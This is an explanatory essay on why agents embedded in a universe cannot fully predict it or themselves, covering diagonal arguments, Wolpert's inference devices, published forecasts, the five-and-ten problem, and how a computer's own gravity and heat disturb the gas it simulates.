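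He also applies Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether a program computes a function with a given property, unless all programs do or none do. It follows that no algorithm can determine, for every possible universe, whether that universe can simulate itself, or whether its self-simulation will be accurate only up to a certain tick. Wolpert concludes that we can never rule out that our own universe is simulating itself accurately now but will fail to later. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which leaves open whether we could settle the question for our particular universe. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish, but we can easily prove that many particular programs do.

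### Shortcuts and computational irreducibility

So far the computer has worked through the environment's history using a fixed amount of computation per tick. Under some laws, it can go much faster. In the toy universe, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its neighbours is on now. Applying this rule twice shows that a cell is on two steps later if exactly one of the cells two places to its left and right is on now. The same pattern holds for 4, 8, 16 and every higher power of two. After 1,024 steps, for example, a cell is on if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away was on at the start.

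One million is the sum of seven powers of two, so a computer can combine these jumps to find the row a million steps ahead in seven updates. The shortcut also explains why the eight-cell universe was empty at step 4. On a ring of eight cells, the cell four places to the left is the same as the cell four places to the right, so we never find exactly one of them on.

Stephen Wolfram, who studied cellular automata in the 1980s, argued that the outcomes of many processes can't be found much faster than by going through their steps. He called these processes computationally irreducible. If the world is irreducible, a computer outside it could still predict its future by using faster hardware, but a computer inside it would not have that advantage because it has to use the same physics as everything else.

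Part of this idea can be proved. Computer scientists showed in the 1960s that some problems take a long time to solve whatever program we use. For inputs of length n, for example, a Turing machine can solve some problems in about n³ steps that no Turing machine can solve in about n². A universe that can run any program without slowing it down much can run the programs that solve these problems. A general shortcut for predicting such a universe would therefore let us solve them faster than the proof allows.

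This result concerns the hardest cases. A universe with no general shortcut may still contain many systems that are easy to predict, such as a lamp that switches on and off or a planet in its orbit. For most systems that seem irreducible, the evidence is that nobody has found a shortcut, which doesn't prove that none exists.

*The Slowdown Theorem* claims a proof for one physical system, a classical particle that bounces off a sharp wedge. It concludes that some experiments in classical physics have undecidable results and that there is a definite lower bound on the irreducibility of physical laws. It also argues that the hypothesis that the universe is a computer simulation can account for events only after they have happened. The choice of system limits how far this applies. The particle goes one way or the other depending on which side of the edge it hits, and the position of a perfectly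 sharp edge can have endless digits, so predicting a close shot could require any number of them. Real wedges are made of atoms and have blunt edges, and the difficulty wouldn't arise in a universe with finitely many states.

Irreducibility and the delay lemma limit a computer in different ways. The delay lemma depends on the length of the answer, not the time it takes to calculate, so it holds even if the environment is easy to predict. Irreducibility concerns only the calculation time, and it applies even to a computer predicting only its environment.

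For many purposes, an agent needs to predict only its environment. Suppose a shielded computer sits beside a row of a million cells that follow the toy rule. It can calculate the cells' exact states at tick 1,000,000 in seven updates of the row. If each update takes fewer than 100,000 ticks, it will finish long before then. The delay lemma doesn't rule this out, because the prediction leaves out the computer's own memory. But the prediction will be correct only if the cells keep following the toy rule regardless of what the computer writes down.

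## What happens when a prediction reaches the agent it is about?

A row of cells that follows the toy rule does the same thing whether or not anyone has predicted it, but other systems react to predictions. Ismael describes a box with a green light and a red light. If someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one.

The box follows a fixed rule and is simple to build. A bystander can easily predict what it will do by watching which prediction goes in, but the person who must enter their prediction will always be wrong, however much they know about the box.

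Let P be the prediction and A the box's action, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The wiring makes A = 1 − P, but the prediction is correct only if A = P. Both equations hold only if P is ½, and the box has no setting for ½. The box's rule therefore has no fixed point (a value the rule returns unchanged).

### The diagonal argument

The same trick works against programs that predict other programs. Consider programs that take a whole number as input and answer yes or no. The text of each program is finite, so we can number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose a predictor could fill in this table correctly for every program and every input:

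| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Program 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Program 3 | no | no | **yes** |
| Contrary program | no | yes | no |

The contrary program reverses the answers on the diagonal. Given the input k, it runs the predictor to find the predicted answer of program k on input k, then gives the opposite answer. The contrary program is also a program, so it has a number, say 57. On input 57, it runs the predictor on itself and gives the opposite of the predicted answer, so the predictor is wrong about program 57.

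Turing used a similar argument for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. In the usual modern version of his proof, the contrary program uses a predictor to check whether it will itself finish. It then loops forever if the predictor says it will finish, and stops if the predictor says it will run forever, so the prediction is wrong in both cases.

The proof shows that every predictor fails on some program, but which program that is can depend on the predictor. Program 57 calls one particular predictor, so a different predictor might get it right. But that predictor will fail on another contrary program, which calls it instead.

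### Deciders with a deadline

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applied the diagonal argument to decisions. His "deciders" include people, dogs and computers, as long as a Turing machine could in principle simulate how they reach a yes-or-no decision. The undecidability of the halting problem implies that no general method can predict what every decider will decide, or even whether it will reach a decision.

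Real decisions usually have a deadline. In Lloyd's example, a dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain moment has to fight. If having no answer by the deadline counts as a no, a predictor can simulate the decider up to the deadline and report the result. As *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes in its account of Lloyd's argument, a program can then predict every decision, though not always in time.

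Suppose a predictor could always find a decider's answer within the decider's own deadline. We could then build a contrary decider that uses the predictor to predict its own answer and then gives the opposite one. Reversing an answer takes hardly any time, so the contrary decider would also meet its deadline, and the predictor would be wrong about it. A predictor that is always right must therefore sometimes take longer than the deadline. Lloyd adapted this proof from a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. They also showed that if the deadline is T steps, about T² steps are enough to work out what the contrary decider will do.

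Suppose the deadline is 1,000 steps and the predictor works by simulation. The contrary decider runs the predictor, which simulates the contrary decider running the predictor, and so on. The contrary decider gives no answer by step 1,000, which counts as a no. The predictor can report this correctly only after simulating all 1,000 steps, and by then the deadline has passed. If it stops early and guesses, the contrary decider has time to do the opposite.

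So a predictor can't both finish before a program that consults it and predict that program correctly. The delay lemma relied on the length of a complete answer, but here the answer is a single bit.

Lloyd applies the same proof to a decider that answers questions about its own decisions. He concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." He thinks this explains why people feel free even if physics fixes everything they do. He proposes a test with four questions. Am I a decider? Do I reason in a way that a computer could simulate? Can I at least partly model my own behaviour and that of others? Can I predict my own decisions? Anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe they have free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model anything, but Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system meets the criteria,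 though it need not be conscious.

Lloyd's theorem is too weak to support his claim that anyone who wants to know a decision must do at least as much work as the decider. It implies only that a method that has to work for every decider will sometimes be slow. His own example suggests that less work can be enough. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he used to study the menu for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew all along what he would order.

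The theorem also concerns the number of steps a computation takes rather than the time it takes. A computer that runs a thousand times faster than a brain could take twice as many steps and still finish first. The brain's owner could defeat the prediction only by finding out what it was.

### Popper and MacKay on self-knowledge

Lloyd presents his proof as a precise version of earlier suggestions by Popper and MacKay. One of Popper's arguments from 1950 concerns a machine that receives information about its own state. Taking in the information changes the machine, so the information is no longer complete. A predictor could avoid this problem only by learning about a system without affecting it, as if through a one-way membrane. Popper thought no physical predictor could do this.

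In 1960, MacKay made a similar argument about people. Suppose a scientist with perfect knowledge of Ann's brain writes a note at noon predicting that she will order soup at one o'clock. The note describes a brain that hasn't read it. If Ann reads the note and believes it, her brain changes and the description is out of date. The scientist could instead write a note that becomes accurate if Ann believes it. But that note might be inaccurate if she doesn't believe it, so she could reject it without making a mistake. MacKay concluded that no prediction is binding on Ann until she has made up her mind, and that in this sense her choice is free.

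Critics replied that the scientist could keep the original note in a drawer. The prediction would then be true, and Ann would be wrong to deny it, even though reading it would have affected its accuracy. MacKay's argument therefore concerns which predictions Ann could accept, not whether her choice is already settled.

### Wolpert's inference devices

These arguments all involve machines or brains of a particular kind. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) looked for a limit that would hold for any predictor, however powerful, under any laws of physics. He noticed that predicting, observing and remembering all involve setting up a device to answer a question about the world and getting an answer from it.

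Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler version of the theory. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions, X and Y. For each history u in U, X(u) describes how someone sets up the device, including the question they ask, and Y(u) is the device's answer, yes or no. A fact about the world, such as the weather at noon, is another function, Γ(u). The device infers Γ if it satisfies this condition:

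For every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) is "yes" if Γ(u) = γ and "no" otherwise.

Wolpert's smallest example has only three histories. In this version, the fact is the state of the sky:

| History | Setup | Answer | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

Setup 1 always gives the right answer to "Is the sky clear?", and setup 2 always gives the right answer to "Is the sky cloudy?", so the device infers the sky under Wolpert's definition. But it gets the second question right only because no possible history combines setup 2 with a cloudy sky. Wolpert deliberately made the definition loose enough to include devices that are right by accident. This makes his impossibility results stronger, because a device that fails this test would also fail a stricter one.

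His first "demon theorem", named after Laplace's demon, is that for every device there is some fact it fails to infer. The proof uses the device's own answer as that fact. To infer it, the device needs a setup that gives the right answer to "Is your answer to this question no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer isn't no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no.

The question can also be about the future. Suppose Laplace hears a question in the morning and settles on an answer at eleven. He is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside the set of states it could be in if he answers yes. If he answers yes, he is wrong because the universe will be inside the set. He is also wrong if he answers no, provided that the law never turns two different states into the same one, because the universe will then be outside the set. The toy rule does merge states, so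 this version of the question wouldn't always work under that rule.

The theorem holds even if the device answers after the event, and even if someone loads the correct future value into its computer beforehand. It also applies to a team of demons with an overseer who chooses among them, because the whole team counts as one device.

The theorem rules out only a little of what Laplace's demon was supposed to do, and Wolpert says that Laplace was wrong only in a limited sense. A device could predict every storm and eclipse correctly without contradicting the theorem, as long as it failed on a question about its own answer.

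Wolpert's second demon theorem is that two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other's answers. Devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose two such devices, Alice and Bob, could infer each other's answers. Some setup would then guarantee that Bob correctly answers "Is Alice's answer yes?", and another would guarantee that Alice correctly answers "Is Bob's answer no?" Since the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur in the same history. But Bob is correct only if the two answers match, and Alice is correct only if they differ, so they can't both be correct.

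One of two distinguishable devices may still be able to infer the other. In any group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the rest. Two devices that aren't distinguishable can sometimes infer each other, because the two setups that would lead to a contradiction may never occur together.

### Keeping the prediction secret

The red and green box can't contradict a prediction it never receives. If the predictor secretly writes down "green" and then feeds "red" into the box, the written prediction is correct.

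People can often discover a prediction that nobody has told them. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The refusal reveals that the agent expects another accident, and the driver may take more care as a result. Someone who only suspects that a prediction exists could choose at random among n options, leaving the predictor a 1 in n chance of being right. Scriven's contrary person does better by working out the prediction from the same information and then doing something else.

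Scriven believed this ruled out even secret predictions. He wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." But his argument requires the contrary person to know everything the predictor knows and finish the same calculation before acting. If the predictor has one extra piece of information or a much faster computer, a secret prediction can succeed. The number of options also matters. A person choosing between three doors can avoid the doors that two predictors expect, but if a third predictor picks the remaining door, one of the three will be right.

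An agent trying to predict the universe can forecast the weather without the forecast affecting it, and can usually hide a forecast about a rival from that rival. But it can't hide a forecast of its own next choice from itself and still know the forecast, even though secrecy would help most in that case.

### Published forecasts that come true

People who hear a forecast don't always do the opposite, and a forecaster can sometimes allow for their reaction. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked whether a public forecast could be correct even though it changes people's behaviour. Herbert Simon studied the same question for elections that year. Both analyses used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that certain continuous processes leave at least one value unchanged.

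Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay at home if they expect her to win easily, so she loses a quarter of a percentage point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If the forecast is p, her actual share is

v = 60 − 0.25(p − 50)

A pollster who ignores this reaction and publishes 60% will be wrong, because the candidate will get 57.5%. To find a forecast that remains correct after publication, we set v equal to p, which gives 1.25p = 72.5 and p = 58. If the pollster publishes 58%, the candidate loses two points and gets 58%.

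We don't need this particular formula to know that such a forecast exists. When the forecast is 0%, the actual share can't be below it, and when the forecast is 100%, the actual share can't be above it. If the actual share changes without jumps as the forecast rises, the two must be equal for at least one forecast. Brouwer's theorem extends this reasoning to forecasts of several quantities at once.

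The argument fails if the reaction can jump. Suppose the candidate gets 45% whenever the forecast is above 50%, and 55% otherwise. Then no forecast is correct, just as no prediction is correct for the red and green box.

One objection to Simon's proof is that votes are whole numbers, so a vote share can't change continuously. This matters very little in the example above, because in an election with a million voters, rounding could make the best forecast wrong by about one vote. It matters much more when the forecast is about one person who either votes or doesn't.

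A correct forecast may also exist without anyone knowing how to find it. The pollster needs the figure of a quarter of a point, which may be hard to measure. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

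*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* is more optimistic, claiming to prove that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how the forecasts influence the outcomes. It uses a statistical standard of accuracy called outcome indistinguishability, which requires that a chosen set of tests can't distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn using the forecaster's probabilities. A forecaster could meet this standard over many events without being able to say which light the box will flash next.

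Forecasting probabilities might also provide a way around the box. *Fixed points and free will* argues that physics seems to exclude discontinuous effects. The resistance of a real transistor, for example, varies smoothly with the voltage that controls it. If a contrary agent's chance of choosing green varies smoothly with the forecast probability, some forecast must be correct. An agent could try to avoid this by always choosing green when the forecast is close to 50% and tossing a coin otherwise, but its chance of choosing green would then have to jump suddenly between 50% and 100%. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that consult them, also randomise to stay consistent. Even with a correct forecast of "50% green", though, we don't know which light will flash.

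There may also be more than one fixed point. If everyone believes a forecast that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if everyone believes a forecast that it is safe, it survives. Whoever publishes the forecast can then choose the result. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a powerful predictor could control an agent in this way, by choosing which of several self-consistent predictions to reveal. The agent can protect itself because it chooses how to respond to predictions.

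### What the paradox means for determinism

The contrary box is compatible with determinism in the usual sense, which doesn't require any predictor. Some philosophers nevertheless think the box refutes determinism. Takács argues that an omniscient predictor can't exist even in the abstract, and that "scientific determinism" therefore contradicts itself. This may be right if determinism means that a predictor inside the world could foresee everything.

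Rummens and Cuypers show why by adding an outside observer. Suppose the embedded predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer. The laws then fix both the prediction, P = 0, and the box's response, A = 1. An outside observer can calculate both and correctly predict 1. The embedded predictor can calculate this too, but if it prints 1, the box will output 0. Because the laws already fix P and A, requiring P to equal A adds a condition that the world may not satisfy. If the box instead copies the prediction, any prediction satisfies the condition.

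They also suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it" control over predictions about themselves, meaning that they can act as predicted or not. Someone might normally be happy to help a neighbour mend a shed, as everyone expects, but refuse after learning that the prediction was part of a plan to manipulate them. A deterministic mechanism could produce either response.

Ismael agrees that the laws aren't the problem and adds that determinism doesn't guarantee an embedded predictor the information it would need. In a Newtonian universe, a list of past events fixes what happens next only if it is complete, because anything left off the list could interfere. An agent inside the universe can collect facts forever without knowing that it has them all. Relativity adds the problem of Hoefer's starlight, which hasn't reached the predictor yet.

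Whether an agent lacks information depends on its world. An agent in a small cellular automaton might know the rule and the starting row, and know that nothing else exists. If it met a contrary box, its published prediction about the box would still fail, so the feedback problem doesn't depend on missing information.

None of this will probably reassure anyone who finds determinism disturbing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hoefer compares the worry to the thought that we are marionettes. People are alarmed that the strings exist, whether or not anyone can see them well enough to predict the next movement.

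### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that makes choices can be both the predictor and the box. Demski and Garrabrant's problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills shows how such an agent can choose wrongly because it knows its own program, even though nothing in the situation is designed to contradict it.

The agent wants as much money as possible and reasons by searching for mathematical proofs. It knows its own code and the code of its universe:

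```
Agent:
  Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences like
    "If Agent returns 5, Universe returns x, and
     if Agent returns 10, Universe returns y."
  If a proof turns up with x greater than y, return 5.
  Otherwise, return 10.
```

Universe:
  If Agent returns 5, return 5.
  If Agent returns 10, return 10.
```

If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the five, although we would expect it to find no proof that five is better and to take the ten.

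The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any sentence S, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", this is □(□S → S) → □S. Let S be the sentence "If the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 0." The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent will find a proof in which five is better than ten, and it will return 5.
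2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't return 10. In ordinary logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. If S is provable, S is therefore true. The agent's formal system can check steps 1 to 3 for itself, so it can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

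Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would earn nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent takes the five. More thinking doesn't help, because everything the agent has proved is true.

We could change the code so that the agent looks for a proof about either bill and checks short proofs first. In this simple universe, it would quickly prove that each bill is worth its face value and take the ten. But if we rewrote the universe's code in a more complicated form that does the same thing, that proof would get longer, while the spurious one would stay about the same length. The agent could then find the spurious proof first.

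Agents that use probabilities run into the division by zero described earlier. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, and A is the event that it does, then P(A) is 0 and the conditional probability P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) is 0/0 for any outcome B.

With a little uncertainty, the formula gives an answer, but not necessarily a sensible one. Suppose the agent almost always takes the $5 and thinks it would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would cost $1,000 to repair. The expected value of taking the $10 is then $10 − $1,000 = −$990, so the agent keeps taking the $5. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar case with two paths, where the agent always goes left because it would have to be insane to go right.

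A better remedy is to make the agent sometimes try each action unpredictably. It would then occasionally take the ten and learn that it receives ten dollars. One way to do this is to have the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do. The agent becomes a contrary box for its own predictions, which is useful here because it keeps every action possible.

Even with this remedy, an agent can learn the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard and is interviewed by someone who can read its code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, so the agent may learn that stealing is profitable. But if it stole as a normal policy, the interviewer would never hire it.

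### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Philosophers have asked whether a person who is still choosing can have any opinion about what they will choose. Isaac Levi answered that "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn had argued in the 1970s that a model of a decision should not assign probabilities to the options the agent is deciding between.

One argument for this view concerns the bets people accept, which we often use to measure how strongly they believe something. Suppose Emmy is choosing between the two bills, and someone offers her a $90 bet that pays $100 if she takes the five. She should accept and take the five, which leaves her with $15 instead of $10. Paying $90 for a chance of $100 normally suggests at least 90% confidence. Now suppose the bet costs $1 and pays $5. If she accepted it and took the five, she would have only $9, so she should refuse. Refusing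 a bet at those odds normally suggests less than 20% confidence. Her choices depend on how much she can gain by making the bet come true, so they don't reveal a probability.

Another argument is that the probabilities would be useless. To choose well, Emmy has to compare what each bill would bring her, and her chance of taking each one adds nothing to the comparison. Levi also thought she couldn't treat an action as a real option if she was already certain she wouldn't take it. The division by zero is a formal version of this worry.

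James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002. Joyce argued that the betting argument relies on a mistaken view of how to measure belief. Offering Emmy the bet changes her options, so her response can't show what she believed before the offer. Rabinowicz examined the arguments from betting and from uselessness, and concluded that an agent can predict her own choice while deliberating about it.

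Joyce accepted that beliefs about one's own choice don't justify the choice, but he thought they help cause it. On his account, a person who decides to take the ten comes to believe that she will take it, and this belief helps make itself true. Ismael's questions for an oracle illustrate the difference between this case and the contrary box. An oracle that has to answer "Is the answer you are about to give no?" can't be right, but either answer to "Is the answer you are about to give yes?" would be right.

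Everyday experience supports the critics. Most people offered the two bills know at once that they will take the ten, and this doesn't stop them from choosing it. They can also say that if they took the five, they would have five dollars. So people can predict their own choice and still make it, at least in easy cases.

Levi and Spohn still seem partly right, because the five-and-ten agent goes wrong by using facts about its own choice to work out what the other choice is worth. An agent that ignored those facts when comparing its options would avoid this mistake, but it would need some other way to work out what follows from an action it won't take. AIXI has one, because actions are free inputs to every environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has only the code of a universe in which it takes one of the bills, and they don't know of a general method for working out what would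 have happened if it had taken the other.

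## How does the agent's own hardware disturb what it is simulating?

A computer that forecasts what will happen in its own room affects the room by moving electric charge and giving off heat, so an exact simulation of the room has to include these effects. This is true even if the forecast is locked in a drawer, where no one can read it and do the opposite.

To calculate what the air in the room will do, the program has to account for how the computer pushes on it. Those pushes depend on which bits the computer flips and when, and the flips depend on the calculation, which creates a loop.

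Suppose a memory cell stores a 1 by holding electrons in one place and a 0 by holding them 100 nanometres away. If a step of the calculation gives 1 instead of 0, the electrons' electric field and gravity across the room are slightly different. The computer's power use also depends on the data, and security researchers have recovered secret keys by measuring how much power a chip draws. Eavesdroppers have reconstructed the picture on a monitor from its radio emissions.

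These effects are extremely small. A simulation of some systems loses almost nothing by ignoring them, but a simulation of a gas can lose much more, because a small push in a gas grows very quickly.

### How collisions magnify a push

Henri Poincaré gave an example in which errors grow slowly, which Principe (2008) describes in *La réception française de la mécanique statistique*, a history of how French scientists received statistical mechanics. Two small planets circle the sun undisturbed, and one moves a thousandth of a second of arc further each day than the other. After ten thousand years they are one degree further apart. The error grows in proportion to time, so halving the error in daily motion doubles how long a prediction stays good.

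Gas molecules behave differently because they bounce off round objects. The mathematician Émile Borel compared them to a narrow beam of light reflecting off a series of spherical mirrors. Each mirror spreads the beam further, and after enough reflections, rays that started almost together hit different mirrors.

We can estimate the rate of growth for air at room temperature and normal pressure. Treat a nitrogen molecule as a hard ball of radius r = 0.2 nanometres. On average it travels about λ = 60 nanometres between collisions, a distance physicists call the mean free path, at about 480 metres per second. The time between collisions is therefore

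τ = 60 nanometres ÷ 480 metres per second = 0.125 nanoseconds

Now suppose something has moved a molecule sideways by a small distance x. It hits the next molecule slightly off-centre, which changes the direction of its rebound by an angle of about x/r. By the end of its next free path, this angle has carried it sideways by about λ × x/r. Each collision therefore multiplies the displacement by about λ/r, which is 300. After n collisions, an initial displacement x_0 has become

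x_n = x_0 × (λ/r)^n

Once x_n is as large as r, the molecule may miss a collision that it would otherwise have had. We can take this as the point where a prediction that ignored the push fails. The number of collisions before that happens is

n = log(r/x_0) ÷ log(λ/r)

A push 300 times weaker delays the failure by only one collision, or an eighth of a nanosecond. The forum writer gabrieldwu imagines a mind that knows the position of every atom to within 10^−50. If that figure is in metres and the mind has no other source of error, then by the formula the failure comes after 16 collisions, or two nanoseconds.

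Borel found a similar growth rate in a 1925 treatise. Principe reports Borel's result for a point bouncing among fixed spheres of radius ε, typically a distance l apart. The region where the point might be grows by a factor of about l²/ε² at each bounce, which is l/ε in each of the two sideways directions.

### Borel's gram of matter

Borel wanted to show that nobody could ever know the forces on a gas well enough to follow its molecules. In 1906 he pointed out that the changing attraction of the stars slightly affects any experiment. Borel (1913), in *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité*, estimated that moving one gram of matter in a star by one centimetre changes the gravitational field on Earth by far more than one part in 10^100. He wrote that we would have to ignore changes of that size unless we put the whole universe into our equations.

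In his 1914 book *Le Hasard*, Émile Borel imagined a tiny mass so far away that its light would take billions of years to reach us. He estimated that each collision magnifies an error about tenfold, and that a molecule has about a thousand collisions per microsecond. At that rate, an error of one part in 10^100 would grow as large as the quantity itself after a hundred collisions, or a tenth of a microsecond. He concluded that a gas with one exact set of positions and speeds is a "pure abstract fiction", and that physicists should study a bundle of possible gases instead.

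Léon Brillouin took up the example in the 1960s, and some later writers credit him with putting the gram in a star, although Borel had already done so.

We can check Borel's claim with the formula above. Let the mass M be one gram, at a distance D of four light years, or about 4 × 10^16 metres. Its gravity accelerates a molecule by GM/D², where G is Newton's gravitational constant. Moving the gram a distance s further away changes this acceleration by about 2GMs/D³. If s is one centimetre, the change is 2 × 10^−65 metres per second squared. Over one free flight of 0.125 nanoseconds, it displaces the molecule by

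x_0 = ½ × (2 × 10^−65) × (1.25 × 10^−10)² ≈ 1.6 × 10^−85 metres

The molecule's radius is about 10^75 times larger than this, and 75 ÷ log₁₀(300) is about 30. The prediction would therefore fail after 30 collisions, in just under four nanoseconds.

There is a mistake in this estimate. The gram pulls almost equally on every molecule in the gas, and if they all shift by the same amount, they still hit each other in the same way. Only the difference between the pulls on two colliding molecules can change their collision. Since they start about one free path apart, this difference, known as the tidal effect, is about

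Δa = 6GMsλ/D⁴

This change is more than 10^23 times smaller than the one we used before, but the number of collisions rises only from 30 to 40, and the time from four nanoseconds to five. Gravity travels at the speed of light, so those five nanoseconds begin four years after someone moves the gram.

### A computer one metre from the gas

An agent's computer is much closer than a star. Suppose it is one metre from the gas and moves one gram by one centimetre, as a mechanical part might. The calculation has three steps:

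1. The tidal effect is 6 × (6.67 × 10^−11) × 10^−3 × 10^−2 × (6 × 10^−8) ÷ 1⁴, or about 2.4 × 10^−22 metres per second squared.
2. The displacement over one free flight is ½ × (2.4 × 10^−22) × (1.25 × 10^−10)², or about 1.9 × 10^−42 metres.
3. The molecule's radius is about 10^32 times larger, and 32 ÷ 2.48 is about 13 collisions.

If the computer instead moves a single electron by 100 nanometres, as in the memory cell, the push is about 10^32 times weaker, because an electron has about 10^27 times less mass than a gram and moves 10^5 times less far. Dividing 32 by 2.48, as before, gives 13 more collisions, for a total of 26. These take a little over three nanoseconds, about as long as gravity takes to cross the metre.

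The table gives the tidal estimates for these cases and the number of collisions if each one magnified errors only tenfold, as Borel assumed. The last row compares universes with and without one extra electron 10^26 metres away.

| Change | First displacement (metres) | Collisions, 300-fold growth | Collisions, tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gram moved 1 cm, 1 metre away | 2 × 10^−42 | 13 | 32 |
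| 1 electron moved 100 nm, 1 metre away | 2 × 10^−74 | 26 | 64 |
| 1 gram moved 1 cm, 4 light years away | 7 × 10^−109 | 40 | 98 |
| 1 electron added near the edge of the observable universe | 6 × 10^−146 | 55 | 136 |

Other estimates for the last case are similar. A course note by Hammett, based on a textbook exercise by T. Padmanabhan, gives about 60 collisions. Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* reports the same figure from a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry. In ordinary air, 60 collisions take about eight nanoseconds, not the milliseconds given in the article.

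The calculation crudely assumes that molecules are hard balls that all collide at the same angle, and it ignores that many of the pushes point in less effective directions. These errors have little effect on the result. If the first push were a thousand times weaker than we assumed, the prediction would fail about one collision later. With tenfold growth, the prediction still fails within 20 nanoseconds in every case in the table.

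This is a failure to predict which molecule hits which, and it doesn't follow that anyone would notice a difference in the room. gabrieldwu claims that human events would unfold measurably differently within minutes of a distant electron's gravity reaching Earth, but gives no calculation for the steps between molecules and people. Hammett says butterflies can't make it snow in New York in July, however hard they flap their wings, so some averages remain predictable.

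### Quantum uncertainty is larger than these pushes

The molecules in the table follow classical physics, with exact positions and speeds that real molecules don't have. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated how soon quantum uncertainty makes colliding balls unpredictable, even if nothing outside disturbs them.

Quantum mechanics doesn't allow a ball to have both an exact position and an exact sideways speed. If we fix its position more precisely, its sideways speed becomes less certain, and it may drift further before the next collision. Albrecht and Phillips chose the compromise that gives the smallest total uncertainty about where two balls will meet. They then let this uncertainty grow from collision to collision, as we did with the push. Their results include these:

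| System | Smallest initial uncertainty (metres) | Radius of ball (metres) | Collisions before quantum uncertainty dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 2.9 × 10^−9 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | fewer than 1 |
| Water at body temperature | 1.3 × 10^−10 | 3.0 × 10^−10 | fewer than 1 |
| Billiard balls | 5.1 × 10^−17 | 0.029 | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10^−18 | 1 | 25 |

In air, the uncertainty in a molecule's position is already larger than the molecule before the first collision. The paper uses a free path of 340 nanometres, but even with our 60 nanometres, its formula gives an uncertainty of about one nanometre, five times the molecule's radius. By comparison, the electron in the computer displaces the molecule by about 10^−74 metres.

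A push also grows differently in quantum theory. Two slightly different quantum states of an isolated system stay exactly as similar as they were at the start, however long they evolve. A brief push that hardly changes the state therefore hardly changes the probabilities of later events. In a real gas, the electron's gravity very slightly changes the probabilities of collisions that were already uncertain, rather than determining within nanoseconds which molecules collide.

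So the gravity calculations apply in full only to a classical universe, where the predictor can't ignore even one of its own electrons. In a quantum universe, an exact simulation of the state must still include the electron's effect, but a simulation that only needs nearly correct probabilities can leave it out.

Both calculations also assume that a distance can be as small as we like. The Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres, is the scale at which physicists expect quantum effects to change the nature of space. The gram one metre away moves a molecule about a ten-millionth of that distance. If space were made of separate units, we couldn't treat such a push as a tiny shift. It might change a digit in the universe's state or have no effect, depending on the physical law.

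### Heat from erasing a bit

The heat from a computer is a much stronger disturbance than its gravity. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Erasing a memory cell merges two states, because the cell ends up holding 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before. The toy universe's rule can merge states too, but the known microscopic laws don't, so the difference between 0 and 1 must survive somewhere outside the cell. It usually ends up in the motion of the surrounding atoms, as heat.

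The minimum energy released by erasing one bit is almost half the average kinetic energy of an air molecule. If one molecule received all of it, it would move about a fifth faster. By its next collision, it would be about 13 nanometres ahead of where it would otherwise have been, which is more than 60 times its radius and more than ten times the quantum uncertainty in its position. Erasing one bit can therefore disturb the air immediately, without a long chain of collisions to magnify the effect.

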